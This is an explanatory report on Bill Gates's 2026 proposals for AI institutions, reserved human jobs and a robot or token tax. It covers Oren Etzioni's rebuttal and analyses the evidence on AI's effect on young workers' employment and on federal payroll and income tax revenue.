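# Oren Etzioni's reply to Bill Gates on AI, jobs and taxes

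## What Gates proposed and how Etzioni answered

On August 26, 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words on what artificial intelligence will do to society. He argued that AI will permanently destroy many jobs and that no one has a plan for dealing with it. As a start, he proposed new public institutions, a class of jobs kept for people, and a tax on AI and robots. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied the same week with a column in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Etzioni thought Gates had described the problem correctly but had mostly chosen the wrong remedies.

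### The two men and the earlier argument

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 and now chairs the Gates Foundation, the charity through which he is giving away his fortune. He still has money in the industry he is warning about. CTV News reported that he acknowledges deep financial ties to technology and says the profits from his investments will go to the foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over the next two decades. The essay doesn't seem to be a pitch for those investments, since a tax on AI use would presumably cost some of the same companies money. But Gates conceded to The New York Times that his wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the interview, as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

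Etzioni is a professor emeritus at the University of Washington. According to the university's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, he was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, from 2013 until late 2022. Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, funded the institute. Etzioni also has commercial interests: he is a partner at the venture capital firm Madrona, once sold a company to Microsoft, and sits on the board of the company that makes ElliQ, an AI companion for old people that he praises in the column. Neither Etzioni nor Gates is an economist, though they disagree mostly about economics.

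Both had been making versions of these arguments for nine years. In February 2017 Gates told the news site Quartz that governments should tax companies' use of robots, both to slow automation temporarily and to pay for jobs looking after the elderly and children, as Delaney (2017) reported. Economists were unimpressed, and Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, thought such a tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress". Also in 2017, as Etzioni recalls in his GeekWire column, he wrote in the magazine WIRED that people who had lost their jobs to machines should move into care work, and that wages there would have to rise, at considerable cost, to attract them. The two positions were rather close at that point, since both men wanted more people in care work and Gates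 had named a way to pay for it.

Gates returned to the subject in January 2026, in a letter that Pringle (2026) covered for Fortune. He wrote that AI's effect on the job market would grow over the next five years and that governments should use 2026 to prepare. By August he had concluded that they were not preparing.

### Why Gates expects this transition to be different

Gates warns that AI will eliminate jobs, that it will give criminals and governments new ways to do harm, and that it may stunt children who grow up with AI companions instead of friends. Etzioni's reply is almost entirely about job losses.

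Gates thinks two things made the move from farm work to office work bearable, and that both are missing now. People often cite that move as reassurance that today's workers will find new jobs too. First, it took several generations, whereas he expects AI to hit law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing "over the course of a decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026). Second, the new office jobs needed human thinking, which the machines of the day could not supply but AI can. Gates writes that some new jobs will appear, but that without the right policies there will be "far fewer than exist today".

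Gates told the Times that AI will spread across the whole economy, leaving little room for any industry to hire the workers another has let go. He also does not expect the losses to reverse as they do after a recession. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and fell once demand, investment and growth returned. Gates thinks AI may never push unemployment that high, but that a recovery in demand will not bring back work that a machine now does.

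Gates also explains why companies will not hold back on their own. Once one firm adopts AI or robots and uses the savings to cut prices, its competitors have to follow or lose customers. If the established firms all refuse, start-ups will do it. The largest change comes when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because a company then no longer needs people to check the output and has a strong financial reason to cut those jobs too.

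Gates expects AI to take over work in sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal services early, followed by tasks such as assessing loan applications and triaging patients. He expects robots to begin competing for some physical work in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade; on the podcast that accompanied GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words* (2026), he guessed that robots were "only a couple of years" away. In a few areas, including software engineering, he expects lower costs to create new demand, making the net loss of jobs smaller. This concession is larger than it looks, because cheaper output leading to more demand is one of the main ways earlier technologies created work, and the size of the loss Gates predicts depends heavily on how many other occupations follow the same pattern.

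Gates told the Times that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" and that he was staking everything he knows on it. But he writes that AI has so far hit white-collar jobs "modestly", with employment falling among young workers in the most vulnerable jobs and holding up among their older colleagues. The rest of the damage he describes is a forecast based on what he thinks AI will be able to do.

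### The three proposals

Gates gives the highest priority to institutions. He wants national bodies that can set priorities across government departments, because a labor department may understand the job market but not the security risks, and a business regulator may understand monopoly but not what AI does to teenagers. He recalls that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government went through its biggest reorganization since the Second World War to improve one function, national security. AI affects that function as well as employment, schooling, taxation, energy and elections. He also wants a new international organization that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He admits this will take years, so he wants the countries that host the leading AI developers to begin now by meeting to agree on shared norms.

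The second proposal is the most unusual. "Human Reserved" is Gates's name for work that society keeps for people even where machines could do it. As AI improves, he writes in a passage that The National (2026) quotes, "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do". His comparison is with a nature reserve, where a country could build roads and houses and chooses not to. He gives two grounds for reserving a job:

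- The work is personal in a way that makes a machine the wrong thing to do it. Gates's example is a robot telling a patient that he or she has an incurable disease. He also has in mind the caregivers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease.
- The people who do the work could not easily do anything else. Here the example is a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction and whom nobody can simply send to work in an elder care facility.

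In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates adds that protection could be permanent or temporary, with temporary protection for workers who realistically cannot change careers. He would still allow AI in some protected fields, where a teacher or a nurse might keep the job and use AI to do it better. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it", society might initially reserve 40% of jobs, and he could not get the figure any higher. He told GeekWire that he had talked the problem through with the chatbot Claude, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work around. He leaves several questions for the public to settle, including who decides which jobs to reserve, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not.

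The third proposal is a tax on AI tokens and robots. A token is a small piece of text, about a word or less, that AI companies use as the unit for measuring and billing the use of their models. A token tax charges for the tokens an AI system processes, either as a fixed amount per token or as a percentage of their price. A robot tax is any tax, or any loss of a tax deduction, that makes it more expensive to replace a worker with a machine.

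Gates's argument for both starts from how the United States now taxes an employer choosing between a person and a machine. An employer who hires the person owes payroll tax, a tax on wages that employer and employee split and that funds Social Security (the public pension system) and part of Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for the elderly). An employer who buys a robot owes no such tax on it and can usually deduct its whole cost from taxable profit in the year of purchase. The older practice is to spread the deduction over the years the machine is in use, so this immediate write-off brings the tax saving forward. Companies also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so the payroll tax is the part of the comparison that applies only to human workers. Gates concludes that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

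Gates wants the new tax to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net as people work fewer hours and pay less income tax. It should spare uses he regards as purely beneficial, such as making medicine and education cheaper. He concedes to critics that such a tax is economically inefficient, but replies that they overlook what work gives people besides a wage, and that a society growing rich from AI can afford "a little inefficiency". He acknowledges that it would be hard, and told Axios that the change to the tax system he has in mind is "greater than any in my lifetime".

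### Etzioni's verdicts

Etzioni accepts both parts of what he calls the diagnosis. One is that AI displaces young workers first, either because they are dismissed or because employers never offer them the job. He cites new Stanford figures on workers aged 22 to 25. The other is that the safety net depends on taxes on wages, which AI erodes. His responses to the proposed remedies vary considerably.

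| What Gates says or proposes | Etzioni's verdict | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers lose out first, and taxes on wages fund the safety net | Agrees | Employers are leaving jobs unposted more than they are laying people off |
| Tax robots | Agrees | A worker costs payroll tax every year; a company writes off a robot in the first |
| Tax tokens | Rejects | Tokens measure how much an AI system is used, which says little about jobs lost |
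| Build new national and international institutions | Use existing regulators first | New bodies take years, and current agencies already have legal powers |
| Reserve jobs that are deeply personal | Agrees, with a warning | The country is short of care workers, so the rich would outbid everyone else |
| Reserve jobs whose holders have nowhere else to go | Rejects | It protects the job only for a while and makes the service more expensive |

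Etzioni disagrees with Gates less than his column's headline, *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, suggests. The column itself calls the prescription only "mostly wrong", and even that seems too strong. Etzioni writes that he would sign the robot tax tomorrow and send the other two proposals back. Yet he calls Human Reserved the best of Gates's ideas and endorses one of its two grounds. He is also open to new institutions. He thinks the international body might work in the long term, and he wants somebody to build what is missing while the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators use the powers they have. He flatly rejects only the token tax and job protection for workers who have no alternative. Gates has already conceded part of the point about job protection, since the protection he described to Axios for such workers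 is temporary.

Etzioni proposes to tax labor and capital equally, to spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paying jobs, and to build a larger care workforce.

The first item of that program, equal tax treatment of workers and machines, is similar to Gates's robot tax but not identical. Congress could achieve equal treatment by cutting the tax on wages, reducing the write-off for machines, or both, which would remove the existing incentive to choose machines. Gates wants to slow automation and would accept some inefficiency to do so, which suggests that he might tax robots more heavily than equal treatment requires. Etzioni's "tomorrow" doesn't account for this difference. Both men want the tax system to stop favoring machines, but it isn't clear whether they agree on favoring people instead.

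### What Etzioni told ABC News, and what followed

Etzioni also spoke to ABC News by telephone on the day the essay appeared, and he was milder there than in print. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, quotes him as saying that Gates has the prescription wrong "at least in some places". He thought it made sense for Congress to tax robots that replace workers. But he said taxing tokens was "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", and he worried that a tax on American tokens would send customers to Chinese models. "You tax what you want less of", he said. That maxim alone would also count against a robot tax, but Etzioni treats the two taxes differently because buying a robot is a better sign of a lost job than using tokens is, and because customers can easily get tokens from abroad.

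Etzioni also objected that holding AI back until new global agencies exist is hard to reconcile with Gates's own line, "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." This is a little unfair to Gates, who did not say that progress in AI should wait for the new agencies. Gates wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but does not expect to see one. The two men hardly differ on the need for haste. Etzioni told ABC that it was not too late to act, but that in three years it might be.

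Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with taxing either robots or tokens. In October, Etzioni wrote about his debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark in a column, *Etzioni on AI* (2026), and agreed that corporate self-regulation of AI will not work. Gates had already rejected self-regulation, telling the Times, "No, thanks!"

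## Whether AI is taking jobs from young workers first

Etzioni's evidence that young workers lose out first comes from one study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford University economists. It looks at AI-exposed occupations, in which current AI models could do or speed up many of the tasks. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in those occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work. Etzioni reports this correctly and adds that the economists see no widespread displacement. He doesn't mention that they stop short of saying AI caused the gap, a claim both he and Gates need to justify a remedy aimed at AI.

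### How the economists get to 19%

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million people in the United States. The sample includes only full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Keeping the set of firms fixed means that new ADP customers aren't mistaken for new hiring, but it also leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. The sample also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers.

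The economists rank occupations by exposure, using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, and divide the list into fifths. O*NET, a US government catalog, lists the tasks people do in each occupation, and Eloundou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to judge how susceptible each task is to automation by a language model. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

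The fifths contain equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In the ADP data on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of all employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the least exposed had 6.4%. Most 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample, about 57%, worked in the two most exposed fifths.

For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the other three fifths, 100 had become about 110. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives roughly 0.81, so the number of young workers in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The number itself fell by about 11%, and nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations. A boom in jobs for young home health aides would therefore widen the gap even if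 nothing happened to young programmers.

Across all occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by a smaller amount, about 2%. The decline in exposed occupations lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, and growth in less exposed occupations raised it by about 4. Employment in every older age group grew.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a headline fall of 13%, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised to 16% that November. Both figures came from regressions that compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, so staff cuts across a whole firm, for example because borrowing had become expensive, did not count as an effect of exposure. The 19% figure doesn't have this adjustment. Without it, the July 2025 data behind the 13% figure show a gap of 15%, so Etzioni is right to compare 15% a year ago with 19% now.

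The economists say they switched because the simpler comparison requires no modeling choices, which is a decent reason, but the within-firm result had also weakened. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and for the revision they filled in many of these and improved the matching of occupations to exposure ratings. When they apply the 2025 method to the new data, the fall for the most exposed fifth is 5.3 log points (for changes this small, close to a percentage), down from 11.7 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. For the second most exposed fifth, the fall is 12.8, slightly larger than before. The most exposed occupations now show the smaller effect, which is awkward for the AI explanation. The economists disclose all this in an appendix, and in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026),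 they accept that it "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI is causing.

### Fewer hires, and fewer layoffs too

Etzioni writes that the damage is coming "as jobs that never get posted" rather than as layoffs. Payroll records support his point about layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it, whether they quit or the firm dismissed them. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for every age group. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of AI dismissals would have pushed separations up. But a gap in hiring between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022. The economists do, however, cite one study, by Hyman and colleagues (2026), that found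 suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California.

Government records also show a drop in hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses data linking employers to their employees and compares industries within states instead of occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment in those industries fell 12% over the next ten quarters, while it held steady in less exposed ones. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a percentage of the workforce, which had shrunk.

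Payroll records don't show whether employers stopped posting the jobs, and the studies of job advertisements don't support Etzioni's wording. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, analyzed more than 238 million US postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In the occupations most exposed to AI, postings for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, and the junior ones leveled off sooner.

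Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, disputes Gates's diagnosis using data on job postings. In *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job-Loss Warnings* (2026), an article from the university's business school, he says that the share of US postings aimed at recent graduates rose from 8.7% in early 2018 to 11.7% when ChatGPT came out and 12.6% at the end of 2025. He argues that this share would be falling if AI were eliminating entry-level work. He also expects employers to want young people because they used AI tools in college and cost less than mid-career staff.

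But Gupta's figures combine all occupations. The overall share could rise even if employers were advertising more entry-level jobs in nursing and fewer in software. The share's growth has also slowed, from about 0.6 percentage points a year before ChatGPT to about 0.3 a year since, which is not what one would expect if AI had made young workers more attractive to employers.

Job postings are an unreliable guide to hiring, because an employer can advertise a job and never fill it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Hiring can also fall without employers deciding to do without juniors, because when fewer people leave, there are fewer vacancies to fill. Human resources executives, however, describe something closer to Etzioni's account. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute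 for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), they see AI's effects more in merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI can automate many of the tasks. It would be safer to describe these jobs as never filled than as never posted.

A survey that people have used to play down the problem counts workers who lost jobs to AI but misses people who were never hired because of it. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in late July and early August 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said yes, while about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement connected to AI. Three percent of that sample is fewer than 40 people. More importantly, a graduate whom nobody hired has no job to report losing, and usually can't tell whether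 AI was the reason. Such people are also hard to insure because they have no previous wage. The survey is good evidence against mass dismissals, but Etzioni doesn't claim those are happening.

### What else could have held back hiring

Timing is the main objection to blaming AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that in the two occupations the original study highlighted, software engineering and customer service, nearly half of the fall among young workers had already happened by June 2023. That gave employers about six months to notice ChatGPT, decide it could replace junior staff, and reorganize. OpenAI did not sell a business version until August 2023. Job postings in the most exposed occupations had also peaked in March and April of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT was released. Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline in junior hiring to about six months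 before ChatGPT, OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reported.

The Stanford researchers have partly accepted this. In a February 2026 update described in the dashboard's notes, they found that with the broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier declines mostly to factors other than AI. But the 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes any gap that opened in the earlier period, which they no longer attribute mainly to AI.

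Measuring such a narrow age band also creates a problem. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. By the end, a quarter of the 22-to-25 group has turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have arrived, so the group is 25% smaller. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues replace those who age out of it. By this reasoning, any hiring freeze reduces the number of young workers first, whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a bad year for advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this by finding a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

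The Google economists suggest that higher interest rates may be the cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, just as postings in exposed occupations peaked, and about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, which the economists regard as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell, which weakens this explanation. When the Stanford economists control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap hardly changes, although they admit that their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025.

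Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Deming favors it, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argue that companies hesitate to put beginners on scattered teams because training them from a distance is difficult. CBS News reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic. The New York Fed economists attribute 64% of that increase to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. The increase was rather small, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

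Studies disagree on whether AI exposure or remote work better explains weaker junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and found that the link with AI exposure grew stronger, while the link with remote work weakened. They also found young workers falling behind in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home. For now, the answer seems to depend on which data are more reliable.

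Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points, depending on what Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for. It gives results for firms in the records since 2018 and for firms in the records since 2021. The economists prefer the 2018 set because they can check earlier trends with it.

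| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of postings offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

None of the four estimates that include education is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The interpretation depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates worse prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some reason unrelated to AI, then adjusting for education removes a distortion and the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, its effect should appear in jobs that need a degree, and the adjustment removes part of what the economists are trying to measure.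 They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems right. They also find that, among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed ones lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education can't explain all of the difference.

The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier gain, and that reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. A rebound from the pandemic should have stopped at that level, so something else has contributed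 to the fall since then, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was AI.

Last, the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 is about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with about 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than unexposed ones in the national survey and slightly worse in the ADP sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference between the sources. Even so, the national survey gives little reason to apply the 19% to all young Americans, though it supports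 the pattern in the white-collar industries where most of the worry is.

### Why graduates' unemployment did not jump

If young people are losing out on jobs, more of them might be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They focused on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, mainly in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because new graduates start looking for work. They also thought 2026 might be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for the effect to show.

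Unemployment among young graduates followed its usual summer pattern in 2026, with no spike compared with the previous four summers and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added "sidelined" graduates, who said they wanted a job but weren't searching and so aren't counted in the official rate. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Across occupations, they found some sign of a link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

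Fairlie and Wu quote Gates's worry about young people entering "a workforce with fewer entry-level openings". Their results don't refute it, because a graduate can miss out on an exposed job without becoming unemployed. Someone who would have become a software developer in 2022 but now works as a home health aide counts as employed in the household survey. In the ADP comparison, the same person is missing from the exposed occupations and adds to the growth of the less exposed ones, and both effects widen the gap. Young people who made such moves would lose pay and career training, but their moves would also mean that the 19% overstates how many young people are without work because of AI.

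The available figures on underemployment, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree, neither confirm nor rule out such moves. The New York Fed put the rate at 42.5% at the end of 2025. According to Quartz (2026), it was 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7%. The underemployment rate is high, but a rise as the Stanford gap widens would be better evidence of such moves, and the rate fell over those few months.

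The choice of comparison group also matters. Fairlie and Wu compare young graduates partly with young people who have no degree, but the Stanford economists find that young workers without degrees are losing ground in exposed jobs too. If AI is hurting both groups, comparing them will hide some of the effect. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, has the same problem in *Class of 2026*. It notes that unemployment has risen for both young graduates and non-graduates over the last three years, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. This reasoning assumes that AI threatens only graduates' jobs, but customer service jobs are also exposed, and many of the people who do them never went to college.

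The two studies also cover different periods. The Stanford gap grew by about four points in the latest year of data, and such a slow change wouldn't necessarily produce a spike in one summer. The household survey also includes few recent graduates of a particular age, so it could miss a modest rise.

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu found nothing like that, and their study is two months more recent than the Stanford data. AI may be affecting entry-level hiring, but by August 2026 it had not left noticeably more graduates with no work at all.

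The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes a spring survey of nearly 1,500 executives by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had cut it. These percentages count employers, not jobs, so a bank that stops hiring a thousand trainees counts the same as a small firm that hires two more.

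Etzioni and Gupta also both cite the national unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in July. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The labor force had shrunk by 178,000 people, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. He said that, by most estimates, this is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero.

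None of this helps much in deciding whether AI is hurting young workers. On the Stanford dashboard, 22-to-25-year-olds held only 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. If a little over half of those jobs were in the most exposed occupations and 11% of those exposed jobs have gone, the loss is about half a percent of total employment. Changes in immigration and retirement could easily hide a loss of that size spread over three and a half years. Gupta is right that there is no economy-wide displacement, but Gates had already described the effect so far as modest.

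### How far AI is the cause

The best reason to suspect that AI is causing the losses is that they vary with how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index that matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations. The index separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds since November 2022 was about 10% lower. The difference was about 4% for 26-to-30-year-olds and close to zero for workers over 40. Collaborative use was not associated with such losses, and occupations with more of it had slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

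Remote work or high interest rates might explain why exposed occupations did badly in general, but they less easily explain why the youngest workers in occupations where people delegate work to a chatbot were hit hardest. The economists also find the sharpest losses in states where people use Claude most. This is weaker evidence, because those states may well have more of the technology firms that overhired in the pandemic. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations from the national comparison barely changes the gap.

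Other results fit the theory less well. If employers wanted fewer young workers in exposed jobs, pay would normally fall too, but trends in base pay differ little by age or exposure. Salaries may be slow to adjust, and the records leave out bonuses and stock. The dashboard's July update shows that employment of young women fell 5.4% over the previous year in the most exposed fifth, but also 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where AI should have had little effect. The results for young men fit the theory better, with employment falling 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rising 1.1% in the least exposed.

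AI probably accounts for some of the gap, and for more of what has opened since 2024 than of what came before, but nobody can yet say how much. Adjusting for education cuts the headline figure by about half, and remote work may explain some of the rest. But if education is the channel through which AI affects jobs, most of the headline figure could still be due to AI. The evidence supports Etzioni's claims that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind and that this happened through hiring. His flat statement that this is "AI damage" goes beyond what the economists he cites are willing to say.

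The word "first" also implies that older workers will be next. Gates believes this, but the Stanford economists make no prediction. One explanation they consider is that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books and makes experience more valuable. If so, older workers might keep gaining while fewer young people get the chance to become experienced. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations has grown by about 10% since ChatGPT came out.

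## How lost wages would reduce tax revenue

Etzioni and Gates also agree that AI threatens public revenue. In his GeekWire column, Etzioni writes that the safety net "is funded by taxes on the very wages that AI erodes", so its income would shrink just as more people came to need it. He is broadly right that taxes on wages fund the safety net, but he describes the erosion in the present tense when it is still a forecast. Tax receipts don't show it yet, and in the budget models economists published this year, AI leaves the federal government better off overall, even when many people lose their jobs.

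### Where federal revenue comes from

The federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30. The table combines Treasury figures for that year from Congress's Joint Economic Committee with budget tables for 2025 from the White House (2026). Tariffs and smaller taxes make up the remaining 6.7%.

| Tax | Fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | Fiscal 2026 ($ billion) | Change | Share of 2026 revenue |
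|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 2,656 | 2,846 | +7% | 52.7% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 1,812 | +4% | 33.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 452 | 381 | −16% | 7.1% |

Personal income and payroll taxes together bring in 86% of federal revenue, but not all of that depends on wages, because personal income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and the profits of people's own businesses. Withholding is a better guide. According to the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) from CBO, Congress's nonpartisan budget office, withheld taxes made up $2.2 trillion of the $3.3 trillion collected between October and April. Most withholding comes out of paychecks, so roughly two-thirds of federal revenue depends on them. Corporate tax's share of revenue has fallen over recent decades, while the combined share of personal income and payroll taxes has grown, according to CBPP's *Where Does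 Federal Tax Revenue Come From?*

Payroll tax provides almost all the funding for Social Security and the part of Medicare that covers hospital care. The combined rate for employer and employee is 15.3%, of which 12.4 points go to Social Security and 2.9 to Medicare. Both programs also get some money from income tax on retirees' benefits and interest on their reserves. Unemployment insurance has its own, much smaller taxes on employers. General revenue pays for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), food assistance and most of the rest of Medicare.

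General revenue includes a lot of borrowing. The fiscal 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026), so the government borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent. Etzioni's sentence therefore fits Social Security and hospital insurance closely and Medicaid only loosely. Social Security was also in financial difficulty before AI. It paid out $1.667 trillion in fiscal 2026, over $300 billion more than its share of payroll tax receipts under the White House's split.

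### What the Treasury loses when one job goes

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year. The worker and the employer each pay $4,590 in payroll tax, for a total of $9,180. The employer pays its half on top of the salary, so the job costs it $64,590. A single worker with no children who takes the standard deduction also owes about $5,000 in income tax for 2026. In total, the federal government collects roughly $14,200 a year from the job.

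Now an AI service costing $20,000 a year replaces the worker, who doesn't find another job. The employer's profit rises by $44,590, and the government collects at most $9,364 of that at the 21% corporate rate. This is slightly more than the payroll tax it has lost, but about $4,800 less than the lost payroll and income taxes combined. The final effect on tax revenue depends on who ends up with the saving.

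| Who gets the saving | Federal tax on it | Shortfall against $14,200 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer keeps it and shareholders don't sell | $9,364 | about $4,800 |
| The employer pays out the after-tax profit as dividends, on which shareholders owe 15% | $14,648 | none |
| Customers get all of it through lower prices | nothing at first | $14,200 |
| A foreign AI supplier takes most of it by charging $60,000 | $964 | about $13,200 |

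Many American shares are held in retirement accounts and endowments, which owe no ordinary income tax on dividends when they receive them, so the dividend case is less reassuring than it looks. If the company reinvests the profit instead and its share price rises, shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs never pay income tax on the gain up to that point.

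Gates expects competition to lower prices. The United States has no federal sales tax, so the Treasury gets nothing directly when a shopper pays less. It would recover some of the money later, when the shopper spends the savings on something else and they become other people's wages and profits. If the customer is another business, its taxable profit rises immediately.

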